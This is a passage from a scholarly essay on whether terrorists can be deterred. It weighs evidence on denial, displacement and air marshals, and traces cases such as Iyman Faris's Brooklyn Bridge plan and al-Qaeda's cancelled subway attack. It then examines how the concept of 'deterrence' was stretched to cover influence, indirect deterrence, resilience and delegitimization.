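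In *Testing Deterrence by Denial*, Stein and Levi (2023) reviewed such experiments and near-experiments to judge whether denial would deter terrorists. Stein, a political scientist, had earlier found few successes of deterrence between states in her work with Lebow, but she and Levi concluded that denial works by raising the risk of failure. They also concluded that physical protection and human guards can deter terrorism, while public surveillance is less effective. Studies of individual offenders, gangs and mafias led them to expect that denial would not displace terrorism.

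The first of these conclusions applies to terrorism more easily than the second. Burglars and terrorists both want to succeed, and a locked door is an obstacle to both. Surveillance may work less well on terrorists than on burglars, since a camera mainly helps the police identify someone afterwards, and an attacker who expects to die or wants publicity may not care about being identified.

Whether security measures displace attacks depends on what offenders do after they give up on a target. A teenager who finds a car locked may just go home. A militant group has more reason to try again, because it has recruited people and spent months and money on an attack, and may lose members if nothing happens. It can also look for a target in another city or use another weapon, and researchers who count crimes a few streets away would miss either change. People who attack alone are probably more like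 ordinary offenders, because many have only one plan and few skills.

Crime researchers can miss displacement even in their own field. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes a study that interviewed people under arrest and found that some offenders had stopped while others had found ways to continue. The usual crime statistics could miss much of this. Enders and Sandler's evidence should therefore count for more than the experiments in judging whether terrorists switch to other kinds of attack. Their method is weaker, but their evidence comes from terrorism.

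Terrorism researchers have borrowed other ideas from criminology, especially situational crime prevention, which aims to reduce opportunities for crime instead of changing the people who commit it. *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* reviewed ten years of this work and found much support for the approach. It also found problems with data and methods, and too few studies that considered several causes at once.

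### Crowds, streets and barriers

Recent attackers in Europe have mostly chosen places with little protection. Hemmingby's *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality* found that militant Islamists in Western Europe almost entirely avoided well-protected targets and increasingly preferred unprotected ones. Slocombe and Monaghan's *Empirical Evidence for Terrorist Targeting Frameworks* (2025) examined 22 cases from Great Britain and found that the offenders tended to avoid locations that were highly secure, far away or unrelated to their ideology.

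Deterrence by denial would produce this pattern, but chance could too, since most places where people gather have little security. If one in twenty possible targets were highly secure and 22 attackers ignored security, there would be a 32 percent chance that none of them picked a secure target. A researcher would need to know which places the attackers could have chosen, and how many of those were protected, before treating their choices as a response to security.

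These attackers had also all chosen a target, so the data leave out anyone whom security persuaded to give up. If security influenced the attackers who were included, it moved them elsewhere.

Vehicle barriers can move an attack instead of preventing it. Suppose a city has 50 busy shopping streets and puts steel posts at the ends of five. An attacker who planned to drive into a crowd can choose one of the other 45, or attack with a knife instead. The posts may still save lives if the other streets are emptier or if he kills fewer people with a knife. To measure this, the city would have to count attacks of every kind on all 50 streets, but it might have only one attack in ten years, which is too few to measure the effect.

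In April 2025, Marchment, Clemmow and Gill published *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*, a plan to map the evidence on protecting crowded places. They intended to record how strong the evidence is for each measure and how the measure works. They need to record how it works because, as with the concrete barrier at the embassy, a count of attacks can't show whether a barrier physically stopped trucks or deterred drivers from trying.

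### Air marshals and the missing evidence

The United States spent about $800 million in the 2015 fiscal year on air marshals, armed officers who travel on selected flights. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the service, told auditors that deterring attacks was one of the marshals' primary contributions.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that TSA had no information on whether air marshals or any other aviation security measure deterred attacks. TSA did have data on detection from about 12,000 covert tests a year, in which testers tried to get forbidden items past its staff. Such tests can measure how often screeners miss a weapon, but they can't show how many people were deterred from bringing one.

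Air marshal officials pointed out that nobody had hijacked a US airline's plane since 2002. GAO replied that the officials had no specific evidence that marshals had contributed to this. Airlines had also reinforced cockpit doors, and passengers who remembered September 11 were more likely to fight back. A long period without hijackings can also be a poor guide to how safe the system is. Dugan and her colleagues' data show no hijackings from US airports for eight years from 1992, one failed attempt in 2000, and then the four hijackings of September 11.

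Other officials cited a 2014 article in an online al-Qaeda magazine, which advised attackers to avoid airports that had a certain security measure. This is better evidence because it comes from the people TSA wanted to deter, and it suggests that they had taken the measure into account. But attackers could follow this advice by using other airports, so the article supports displacement at least as much as a fall in attacks.

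Air marshals may not deter many people. Critics writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimate that marshals can be on little more than 5 percent of flights. If coverage were random and a marshal always stopped a hijacking, this would reduce a hijacker's chance of success from, say, 50 percent to only 47.5 percent. A plot against four planes would have a 19 percent chance of meeting at least one marshal. But TSA does not assign marshals randomly, so the chance of meeting one may be higher on the flights that terrorists most want to attack. Hijackers may also overestimate that chance, since they can't see which flights have marshals.

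Arrest figures would not establish whether air marshals deter hijackers either, because marshals who deterred every hijacker would have nobody to arrest. The Air Marshal Association (2024), which represents marshals, told Congress that it knew of no terrorist or plot found through Quiet Skies, a program that sent marshals to watch selected passengers. This is a serious criticism of a program meant to find terrorists, but it is much weaker evidence about whether marshals deter hijackers.

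GAO suggested that TSA could learn more by using proxy measures, which stand in for something hard to observe, or by running simulations in which testers play attackers. Researchers at a center funded by the Department of Homeland Security proposed letting covert testers choose their own method of attack, to see which security measures they avoided. Testers know a lot about airports, but they may know more about the weak points than a real plotter would, and they don't risk death or prison.

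TSA officials agreed such work would be useful. One said it might show the point at which adding more marshals would bring little extra deterrence. TSA's risk office had asked for money to study deterrence in 2017, but the request was on hold because of limited funding.

TSA has since done some of this research. GAO reports that from 2018 to 2021 TSA analysts studied "threat shifting", meaning how adversaries respond to the security they perceive, for checkpoint screening, checked baggage and air marshals. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security also studied whether it could measure the deterrent effect of dogs that screen passengers. TSA officials said they had used the findings in decisions, for example when considering whether to screen aviation workers. GAO had recommended that TSA explore and pursue methods of assessing deterrence, and it then closed the recommendation as implemented.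 GAO's account of the results includes no estimate of how many attacks any measure deters.

TSA wanted to learn from the research how to provoke "advantageous threat shifting" by making security more visible, more frequent or less predictable, which amounts to displacing attacks on purpose. This can be sensible, because a bomb that may kill hundreds of people on an airliner would usually kill fewer in a street. But TSA could judge whether a shift was advantageous only if it knew where the attackers went next.

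## Can the attackers' own decisions show that they were deterred?

Plotters sometimes leave a record of their reasons, which counts of attacks and plots can't show. They write letters, send messages that intelligence agencies intercept, talk to interrogators and testify in court. TSA officials used this kind of evidence when they cited the al-Qaeda magazine that warned attackers away from certain airports. One good record of a decision could settle whether attackers were deterred when years of statistics could not, but few of the public records are good enough to do this.

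### What would settle it

Researchers usually assess such records by process tracing, which means breaking an explanation into steps and checking whether each step left the evidence it should have. If the guards at the station deterred the plotters, then the plotters had the motive, means and opportunity to attack, noticed the guards, concluded that the attack would probably fail, and gave it up for that reason. Researchers then test each rival explanation the same way.

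The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several tests that researchers still use. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out. If the leader of the cell never saw or heard about the guards, they didn't deter him. Passing the test proves little, because he may have seen the guards but called off the attack because of a quarrel with the bomb-builder. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. An example would be a message, later found by the police, that the leader sent to the bomb-builder on the evening of his visit, saying that guards now search every bag, that the carrier would never reach the ticket hall, and that the builder should take the bomb apart. He wrote it at the time, to someone he had no reason to deceive, and he had the authority to stop the attack. If the bomb also worked and the police had not yet heard of the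 cell, the case for deterrence would be about as strong as it can get.

Bayes' theorem shows how much the two kinds of evidence differ in strength. Suppose an investigator starts out 50 percent confident that guards deterred the plotters. She expects to find such a message in 20 percent of cases where guards deterred the plotters and in 1 percent of cases where something else stopped them. Finding one would raise her confidence to 95 percent. Not finding one would lower it only to 45 percent, since most people who give up a plot don't write down why. Evidence that the leader had seen the guards is much weaker. If she expects it in 95 percent of cases of deterrence and 60 percent of the others, finding it would raise her confidence from 50 to just 61 percent.

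### The Brooklyn Bridge

The US Department of Justice's *Ohio Truck Driver Pleads Guilty to Providing Material Support to Al Qaeda* (2003) gives the account that Iyman Faris, a truck driver in Columbus, Ohio, accepted when he pleaded guilty. In early 2002 he met a senior al-Qaeda leader in Pakistan, who asked him to get "gas cutters" for severing the suspension cables of a bridge in New York, as well as tools for derailing trains. Faris went home in April 2002 and researched the cutters and the bridge online. Over the next eleven months he sent several coded messages saying he had not managed to get the equipment. After looking at the bridge in person, he decided that the plan was unlikely to succeed and sent the message "the weather is too hot."

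ABC7 New York's *List of foiled terror attack plots in NYC since 9/11* says that Faris "was deterred, in part," by New York police's 24-hour coverage of the bridge. The claim has a basis in the plea documents, which give the bridge's "security and structure" as his reasons. The wording of the message also seems to fit, since "heat" is slang for the police.

An FBI summary of Faris's interviews gives different reasons. Chief Judge Wilkins (2004) quoted it in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Iyman Faris, Defendant-appellant*, the appeals court decision upholding the conviction. According to the summary, Faris thought the bridge would be impossible to bring down because of its construction and the amount of traffic on it. The quoted passage does not mention police. Faris said he had made up the phrase about the weather himself and assumed the al-Qaeda leader would understand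 it, so the phrase is weak evidence of what worried him.

The timing makes it harder still to credit the police. Eric Lichtblau reported in *U.S. Cites al Qaeda in Plan to Destroy Brooklyn Bridge* (New York Times, June 2003) that the police department had learned of the plot in March and responded by adding patrols on land and water. A law enforcement official told him that Faris was the main reason for the security then visible on the bridge. Faris had already visited the bridge before those patrols were added, so they can't have influenced that visit. Some police were probably there before March, but it is hard to check what he saw because the Justice Department dated his visit to late 2002 and the FBI summary dated it to February 25, 2003.

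| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Police on the bridge (deterrence by denial) | The plea documents mention "security" | The quoted FBI summary gives other reasons, and the city added patrols only after learning of the plot |
| The strength of the bridge | Both accounts mention it | One official told Lichtblau that someone with enough time, and out of sight, could do it |
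| No cutting equipment (incapacity) | Faris repeatedly reported that he couldn't get it | It doesn't explain why he advised against the plan after seeing the bridge |
| Arrest (disruption) | The authorities arrested him soon after the message | He had already reported that the plan was unlikely to work |

Why Faris advised against the plan is a separate question from why the bridge survived. He most likely advised against it because of the bridge itself, since that is the one reason both accounts share. The police may have added to his doubts, because cables that take a long time to cut are a bigger problem if an officer is likely to come past. But the bridge would almost certainly have survived without any police on it, because Faris had no cutters and thought the plan would fail. His arrest then removed the chance that he would try again. That may have mattered even though he had already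 advised against the plan, because Lichtblau reported that officials understood the message to mean that al-Qaeda should postpone the attack.

If the strength of the Brooklyn Bridge discouraged him, that was not deterrence as Trager and Zagorcheva define it, because they require the defender itself to impose the costs that the attacker fears, at least in some circumstances. Nineteenth-century engineers made the bridge strong so that it could carry traffic, not to discourage attackers.

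Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly told reporters that the city's spending on security "may have saved the Brooklyn Bridge." ProPublica's *How the NYPD Overstated Its Counterterrorism Record* quotes the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, who compared cutting the bridge's cables with a blowtorch to demolishing the Empire State Building with a firecracker. If Bergen is right, the bridge was never in danger, though a guard there could still have deterred Faris from trying.

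Faris is an unreliable witness. He had spent months failing at the task al-Qaeda gave him, and blaming the bridge was less embarrassing than admitting that he couldn't find the tools. He may not have been trying very hard. When the leader asked why he had sent no information about ultralight aircraft, Faris told him to look it up on the internet, according to the FBI summary. According to *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General John Ashcroft* (2003), however, the coded messages described him as still trying to get the equipment.

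He later tried to withdraw his guilty plea. His lawyers said that someone had threatened to send him to Guantanamo Bay, and that he could not have driven his truck across the bridge, which is closed to tractor-trailers. The court was not persuaded, and pointed out that he could have used another vehicle. It had to decide whether his plea was valid, and whether the police or the cables had discouraged him did not affect that. A psychiatrist who examined him reported that his mixture of impulsiveness and calculation made his motives very hard to judge.

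### The subway attack that al-Qaeda called off

In *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind described a plan to release hydrogen cyanide in New York subway cars. An informant he called Ali told the CIA that the attackers had visited the city in the fall of 2002 to study the locations and were 45 days from striking. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, then called off the attack, but Ali did not know exactly why.

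If this account is true, disruption and incapacity are poor explanations, because the attackers were nearly ready and stopped when Zawahiri's message reached them. His reasons remain in dispute. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested in the Oval Office that American pressure on al-Qaeda might have become too great, or that Zawahiri might have thought the attack too small to follow September 11. Only the first would give the United States any credit, and even then somebody would have to establish whether the pressure had frightened Zawahiri or damaged his organization.

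Rolf Mowatt-Larssen favored the second possibility in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. After September 11, he had led the US government's effort to find out whether al-Qaeda had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He reported in 2010 that Zawahiri had cancelled the attack for "something better," and argued that al-Qaeda's leaders saw little value in crude poisons. In the earlier notation, they held back because B, the value of success, was too low compared with what they hoped to achieve later, and the defender had done nothing to lower it.

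The phrase is unusually direct evidence because it came from a message by Zawahiri that American eavesdroppers intercepted. But Newsday's *Al-Qaida leader made cryptic threat on NYC* notes that its meaning was still unclear more than six years later. "Better" could mean deadlier, easier to carry out, or less likely to harm al-Qaeda politically. ABC7 New York's list changes the phrase to "something bigger," which removes the ambiguity.

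A third explanation comes from Aimen Dean, a British spy inside al-Qaeda who published a memoir in 2018. According to Orton's *The Memoir of a British Spy in Al-Qaeda* (2019), Dean wrote that Zawahiri feared the attack would help the United States justify invading Iraq, by seeming to show that Saddam Hussein had given al-Qaeda chemical weapons. This is closer to deterrence, because Zawahiri would have been weighing how the Americans might respond. But the United States had not made a threat that depended on what al-Qaeda did. It was already preparing to invade, and did so within weeks even though no attack had taken place.

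Vice's *I Was MI6's Top Spy Inside Al-Qaeda* identifies Dean as Suskind's Ali, so Dean's explanation does not come from a second witness. In 2003 he reportedly could not explain the decision, but fifteen years later he gave a reason for it. He may have learned more in the meantime, since he kept spying on al-Qaeda until 2006. However, Orton doubts that anyone could remember so many conversations in such detail after so long.

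There may not have been much of a plot to call off. An American official told the New York Times in 2006 that nobody had confirmed any of it in three years, including whether the attackers had a weapon or were in New York. ABC News' *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot* (2006) reports that Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, also saw reasons for skepticism. Orton points to one detail that others can check. In February 2003 the authorities arrested a group of men traveling from Saudi Arabia to Bahrain and found plans for the gas device on their laptop. The plans support the claim that the device existed, but they don't show why Zawahiri decided against using it.

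New York's police nevertheless included the subway plot in a list of 14 plots against the city since September 11, and the department and its supporters cited the list as evidence of its success. ProPublica found no evidence that any law enforcement agency had influenced al-Qaeda's decision. Mayor Michael Bloomberg replied that "we'll never know" how many plots the police had prevented, which is true but doesn't justify counting this one.

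### A rebel group in the southern Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva looked for a group that had already shown it would do what a government wanted to deter. They chose the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. In the 1990s, according to intelligence sources they cite, the MILF opened its main camp to foreign jihadists at Osama bin Laden's request. It also let bomb-makers from Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian group allied with al-Qaeda, train people there.

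They argue that American and Philippine threats stopped the MILF from helping al-Qaeda, Jemaah Islamiah and Abu Sayyaf, a smaller kidnapping group. They do not claim that the threats stopped the MILF's own terrorism. After September 11 the two governments threatened to put the MILF on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. In return for restraint, the MILF could expect continued peace talks and some of the autonomy it wanted.

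The MILF did change its behavior. In November 2002 it promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It warned Abu Sayyaf to stay out of its territory, and later provided the army with intelligence and operational support against that group. One negotiator said that the MILF was willing to help as proof that it was not a terrorist group. This statement is the most direct evidence of deterrence that Trager and Zagorcheva offer, because it links the cooperation to the label that the governments were threatening to apply. But the negotiator was speaking to the press during talks, when the MILF had strong reasons to look cooperative.

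They compare this with Operation Balikatan in 2002, when about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers attacked Abu Sayyaf. The operation killed several hundred militants and freed one of three hostages, but the other two died, most of the group's leaders survived, and the center of its violence moved from one island to another. This suggests that force alone achieved less than threats combined with an offer. The comparison is not a controlled test, because Abu Sayyaf lived mainly off ransoms and had no political program for a government to accommodate.

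The MILF may have changed for several other reasons. It had condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States, so its leaders may already have had little interest in al-Qaeda's aims. Helping the army against Abu Sayyaf also hurt a rival in the MILF's own territory. Peace talks had begun before September 11, and Trager and Zagorcheva admit that they can only speculate about whether threats improved the talks.

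The timing is also a problem, because the explicit American warnings they quote come from May and October 2003, after the MILF had made its promises. They reply that the governments had been threatening the group since September 11, probably in part through private channels. That is plausible, but undocumented private threats are weak evidence. The threats may also have partly failed. According to the headline of an October 2003 report that they cite as evidence of the group's ties, Jemaah Islamiah was still working with the MILF.

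The demand on the MILF was also partly compellence, since the group had to end existing ties and help with arrests. That made the case easier to study. Wilner quotes Schelling's observation that giving in to a compellent threat is visible, while doing nothing in response to a deterrent threat is much less so. A joint operation against Abu Sayyaf leaves a record, but there is probably no record of a commander deciding not to invite a foreign bomb-maker back to his camp, which is the kind of decision that would show deterrence.

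### Four killings in Afghanistan

When militants have left no account of their reasons, a researcher can check whether their conduct changes after a threat becomes more real to them. Wilner did this in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (2010), a study of four Taliban leaders whom coalition forces killed. He compared Taliban attacks shortly before and after each death, and reported that the attacks became less successful and less professional and that the mix of attack types changed.

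Lost skill explains much of this without any coercion. When a commander who chooses targets, trains bombers and settles disputes dies, his group loses his experience. His replacement may send equally determined men with worse bombs. If the Taliban attempted 20 bombings in the month before a killing and 20 in the month after, and successes fell from 12 to 8, the killing would have deterred nobody from trying. A drop that size could also easily be due to chance.

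A change in the type of attack is harder to interpret. If the Taliban stopped attacking guarded bases and turned to poorly defended police posts, the new commander might have become more cautious, or he might have lacked the skill to attack a base. Fear can also make a commander less capable. If he believes a drone is tracking his phone, he may stop using it and avoid meetings, so his men plan badly and more of their attacks fail. The threat has influenced him, but he has not decided against attacking. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need something like an intercepted order in which the new commander tells capable fighters to leave a target alone because the last man who attacked it is dead.

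### Whose words survive

Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, was the person best placed to explain what became of Faris's message. Lichtblau identified him as the leader who had given Faris the task. Pakistani and American agents captured Mohammed in March 2003. He later told the Red Cross that he had given interrogators "a lot of false information" after his capture, when they were apparently torturing him. A prisoner in that position may say whatever he thinks will end the interrogation. If his questioners already believe that security measures work, he can learn from their questions what they want to hear.

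Militants also have reasons to mislead when nobody is forcing them to talk. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that in June 2025 Ibrahim al-Qosi, a senior figure in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, wrote that preparations for an attack greater than September 11 were moving slowly but would eventually overcome American defenses. His statement does not reliably show that those defenses had held al-Qaeda back, because an organization that has not carried out such an attack in more than twenty years needs an excuse to give its followers, and would rather blame a strong enemy than admit incompetence.

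Counterterrorism officials also have reputations to protect. Harmouch attributes the absence of a chemical, biological or nuclear attack by al-Qaeda on the United States to relentless American and allied pressure. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who gave most of the credit to the US government, especially the CIA and the National Security Agency. Morell knew far more than the public did, but he was praising his own agency. Mowatt-Larssen, another CIA veteran, thought disruption was one likely explanation, but he also suggested that al-Qaeda had failed to get the weapons it wanted and was unwilling to settle for less. Both explanations leave only a small role for deterrence.

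The surviving records also come from an unusual group, because governments obtain letters and confessions mainly by capturing militants, and they choose which to publish. Even when an abandoned plan reaches court, the reason it was abandoned may remain unclear. Dhiren Barot, a British man, filmed the New York Stock Exchange for al-Qaeda before September 11. According to ProPublica, a British appeals court later said that his plans for the United States might have been "shelved" so that he could concentrate on Britain. If tighter American security was the reason, this was displacement, but he may have just found it easier to plan an attack in the country where he lived.

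A leader's reasons may not be his followers' reasons either. Suskind described the subway attackers as one of many loosely connected cells that paid attention to Zawahiri's wishes but did not depend on him. This cell obeyed him, but another might not have. In the Philippines, a kidnapping gang that had broken away from the MILF in 2001 kept kidnapping people despite the promises the MILF's leaders made the following year.

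## How did "deterrence" come to cover almost any influence?

Zawahiri may have called off the New York subway attack because he thought it would reduce Muslim support for al-Qaeda. That would not be deterrence in the sense used so far, because the United States had neither threatened him with that loss nor made the attack look likely to fail. But many writers since 2001 would call it deterrence, at least if an American campaign had helped turn Muslim opinion against such attacks.

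Deterrence in the narrower sense has four parts: a threat of punishment or failure, a recipient whom the defender can identify and reach, the recipient's continued ability to choose, and the recipient's weighing of losses against gains. Wilner stresses the ability to choose in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart. "Defeat is not deterrence," he writes, because it leaves the loser nothing to decide.

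Even ordinary counterterrorism does not always have all four parts of deterrence. Guards at a station threaten any would-be bomber with failure, though the government may have no idea who that would be. After 2001, writers loosened these requirements much further, usually for a practical reason. This is an example of what the political scientist Giovanni Sartori called conceptual stretching, which means applying a concept to cases that lack its defining attributes.

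### The study that gave up on the word

The widening began with a RAND study that found deterrence too narrow to organize a strategy against terrorism around. The director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had asked RAND and another institute how to deter terrorists, and in particular how to put at risk what al-Qaeda's members valued. Davis and Jenkins, who wrote RAND's report, considered whether the war on terrorism could have a theory like nuclear deterrence, which had guided American planning during the Cold War and which much of the world had accepted as legitimate. They decided that the Cold War theory was a poor model. Even after they "stretched definitions of deterrence", they concluded that the concept was "both too limiting and too naive".

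Davis and Jenkins thought al-Qaeda was hard to deter partly because the United States meant to destroy it whatever it did, a problem Wilner later raised too. Al-Qaeda was also a system of leaders, financiers, recruiters, foot soldiers and preachers, and a threat that frightened a rich donor might not frighten a bomber. Davis and Jenkins also thought that threats alone could not end most terrorism. In their view, states usually had to eradicate terrorists who lived for the struggle itself, as they believed bin Laden did. Terrorists with practical political aims might stop for good if a government first suppressed them and then dealt with some of their grievances.

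They proposed "influence" as the larger category and arranged ten kinds of it from the least to the most violent. The first is co-opting someone, which means bringing him into a group so that he has a stake in how it fares. The next three are offering rewards, persuading and dissuading, none of which needs a threat. The other six all have "deter" in their names. They range from deterring by threat, through raising the risks and defeating attacks, to punishing, defeating or crushing an enemy now to deter the next attack.

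When a government crushes a group, the group has no choices left, so only others who see it happen can be deterred. Davis and Jenkins thought the campaign in Afghanistan was already deterring others, and asked what state leader still believed it was wise to take on the United States. But most leaders had never planned to, so their inaction is weak evidence of deterrence.

Davis and Jenkins also used "deterrence" for a proposal that needed only discussion, and they considered threats undesirable. They wanted people in the Middle East to understand that a smallpox attack on the United States would spread through international travel and kill huge numbers of people in their own region. An attacker who held back for this reason would be weighing harm from the disease rather than from the United States, so this, like the strength of the Brooklyn Bridge, would fall outside Trager and Zagorcheva's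 definition.

Later writers often kept the range of methods but went back to calling it "deterrence". Trager and Zagorcheva quoted Davis and Jenkins's sentence calling deterrence too limiting and naive as an example of the pessimism they wanted to refute. But Davis and Jenkins also thought that states could deter financiers and state sponsors, so the two pairs disagreed partly about how much the word should cover. Davis (2012) still preferred "influence" in *Toward an Analytic Basis for Influence Strategy in Counterterrorism*, a chapter in the book *Deterring Terrorism*. He used models of terrorists' decisions to look for points where outsiders could affect them.

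Sin links the two terms by calling deterrence fundamentally a form of influence, which is true, but not every form of influence is deterrence. The older term probably also appealed because officials knew it, many of them credited deterrence with preventing open war between the superpowers, and a field of scholars studied it. Wilner, who writes approvingly that deterrence "never goes stale because it never stops moving," describes the 1990s as a fallow period for that field and the years after 2001 as a renaissance.

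Some new applications left the definition intact. In *Fencing in Warfare* (2013), Wilner answered the objection that a state can't easily deter a group it is trying to destroy. He argued that the state can still threaten the many other people involved in terrorism, and that even during a war it can deter an enemy from particular acts. Sin's example is a government that fights a group with conventional weapons while deterring it from acquiring chemical or nuclear ones. This fits the definition because the group receives a threat, can ignore it and has a reason to weigh it, as long as the government is holding back some harm it could still inflict.

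### Threatening somebody else

Indirect deterrence threatens a third party that can restrain the attackers, such as a state that shelters or supplies them. Terrorists can be hard to find, whereas these states have capitals and armies that can be threatened. The political scientist Robert Harkavy proposed the idea in 1998, and scholars of terrorism took it up after the September 11 attacks. In Sin's example, the United States tells Iran that it will hold Iran responsible if Hezbollah attacks American interests, and expects Iran to restrain Hezbollah.

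In indirect deterrence, a state might threaten Iran to prevent attacks by Hezbollah. Iran can weigh the consequences and choose whether to comply, so this may be deterrence of Iran in the ordinary sense. Whether Hezbollah is also deterred depends on what Iran does. If Iran threatens to cut off Hezbollah's money, the group may decide that an attack is not worth the loss. If Iran stops sending rockets, Hezbollah may be as eager to attack as before but unable to do it. Both outcomes would count as successes for indirect deterrence, although the second is incapacity rather than deterrence.

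Davis and Jenkins suggested an especially broad threat of this kind. The United States would announce that it would turn its full force on any state or organization that even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction within its borders, and that it would accept weaker evidence of guilt. This lower standard would make states less confident of escaping blame, but it would also give an innocent state less reason to cooperate, because it might be punished anyway.

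### Resilience, repeated force and rewards

Deterrence by denial originally meant making an attack likely to fail. Sin describes how scholars expanded it to include resilience and mitigation, which reduce the effects of an attack that succeeds. The reasoning is that terrorists want effects beyond the attack itself. Bin Laden spoke of hitting the American economy, and he drew encouragement from the Soviet Union's defeat in Afghanistan and later collapse. Davis and Jenkins therefore wanted the United States to show that it could withstand an attack, recover and strike back. They proposed incentives for businesses and infrastructure builders to plan for rapid recovery.

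In the earlier notation, guards lower p, the chance of success, and resilience lowers B, the value of success to the attackers. In the example, B was 100, p was one half and the expected harm was 30, so the attackers went ahead. If a quick recovery would halve B, the expected gain falls from 50 to 25 and they hold back, even though the bomb is just as likely to go off.

Attackers facing a resilient city still have a choice and weigh risks and benefits, but very little threat remains. The city buys backup generators and trains its hospitals for storms and accidents as well as bombs, and it doesn't intend these preparations as a message to anyone. They save lives even if they deter no one, and Snyder would have called that effect defense. Resilience could also lead a determined group to plan a larger attack, because a small one no longer does enough damage to serve its purpose.

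In cumulative deterrence, a state repeatedly defeats or punishes a group so that the group gradually learns that violence isn't worthwhile. In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (2017), Kirchofer credited Israel with considerable but incomplete success against Fatah and Hamas. Six years later, Hamas carried out the deadliest attack in Israel's history. The idea loosens the requirement of a threat, because the state uses force first and the group's memory of it serves as the warning. It also loosens the requirement that the target keep a choice, because each round kills or imprisons some of the people the state is trying to teach.

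Other writers added rewards for restraint. Sin argues that punishment influences would-be terrorists more strongly if a state reserves it for the violent and offers clear economic, political or diplomatic benefits to those who choose peace. Attackers weigh the loss of a reward much as they weigh a punishment. If an attack is worth 20 to them after subtracting the expected harm, the prospect of losing a benefit worth 25 is enough to stop them.

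Theorists can easily treat rewards as part of deterrence because the arithmetic is so similar. Threats and rewards differ in practice, though, because a defender doesn't have to carry out a threat that works but has to keep providing a reward for as long as it works. Other groups can also learn from rewards that threatening violence brings benefits. Davis and Jenkins said that governments should avoid rewarding terrorism, but still thought lasting success required changes in the conditions that fed it.

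### Deterrence by delegitimization

In 2011, Wilner proposed a more radical extension called deterrence by delegitimization. It means attacking the religious, ideological or moral justification for terrorism that attackers and their supporters rely on, instead of threatening them with pain or failure.

Wilner's argument starts from the effort terrorist groups put into justifying what they do. Islamic law largely treats suicide as a sin, so al-Qaeda has to explain why its followers may blow themselves up. If the explanation fails, the group appears to be breaking the religious law it claims to defend. Wilner argued that spreading opinions and information that contradict such justifications might deter both people who are considering violence and the religious groups that help them.

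In *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, Long and Wilner (2014) developed the argument through a close study of al-Qaeda's propaganda. The group recruits with a story that explains past and present events, gives followers an identity and makes its killings acceptable to a wider audience. Long and Wilner wanted opponents to dispute that story in the religious language al-Qaeda uses, a method they described as "targeting what terrorists believe rather than what they value or want". In their view, al-Qaeda loses when its audience comes to see its violence as "mere thuggery". Leaders who fear that reaction, or the loss of active and potential supporters, may change what the group does.

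Suppose a preacher whom the four station plotters respect declares that killing commuters is a sin, and the government helps spread his sermon. The man who was to carry the bomb drops out because he no longer thinks the attack is right, which is changed intent. The leader remains unconvinced, but he cancels the attack because he expects donors to abandon him if commuters die. This is much closer to deterrence, since he could have gone ahead but decided against it to avoid losing the donors. If the leader instead wanted to continue but couldn't find another carrier because the sermon had put off so many young men, that would be incapacity.

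Delegitimization could be credited with all three results. Only the leader clearly weighed losses against gains, and even he received no threat from the government. The sermon was also addressed to everyone rather than to a particular recipient.

In a later chapter, Wilner concedes that delegitimization lies "well beyond the traditional scope of deterrence". He still calls it deterrence because it changes behavior through choice and affects how an adversary weighs costs and benefits. This reasoning fits the leader better than the would-be bomber, unless a guilty conscience counts as a cost. If it does, almost any moral argument against violence is an attempt at deterrence.

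Other scholars classify delegitimization differently. Christina van Kuijck treats it as denial because it takes away an adversary's potential supporters, and Stein and Levi also count it as denial. Tim Sweijs and Samuel Zilincik emphasize the social and psychological costs it imposes, which makes it look more like punishment.

John Sawyer goes further in his objection, distinguishing efforts to discredit a whole organization or ideology from efforts to discredit a particular kind of behavior. Telling people that al-Qaeda perverts Islamic doctrine is meant to shrink the pool of recruits, and Sawyer considers this an offensive measure rather than deterrence. Publicizing how many Muslims its attacks have killed is meant to influence the group's decisions by pushing it away from indiscriminate violence. He admits that the two are hard to separate, since the death toll may also put off recruits.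 Wilner takes these disagreements as a sign that the field is growing, though he calls the concept "still rather fuzzy".

Delegitimization depends on terrorists caring what their audience thinks, and Jenkins has given different accounts of whether they do. Wilner cited him in 2008 as saying that earlier terrorists, unlike today's, tried not to alienate the people they claimed to represent. But in 2002 Davis and Jenkins wrote that terrorists do worry about these people and sometimes back away from tactics that seem to have gone too far. If the second view is right, a leader might respond to delegitimization by choosing victims whose deaths his supporters would accept, which would reduce one kind of attack and shift others to different targets.

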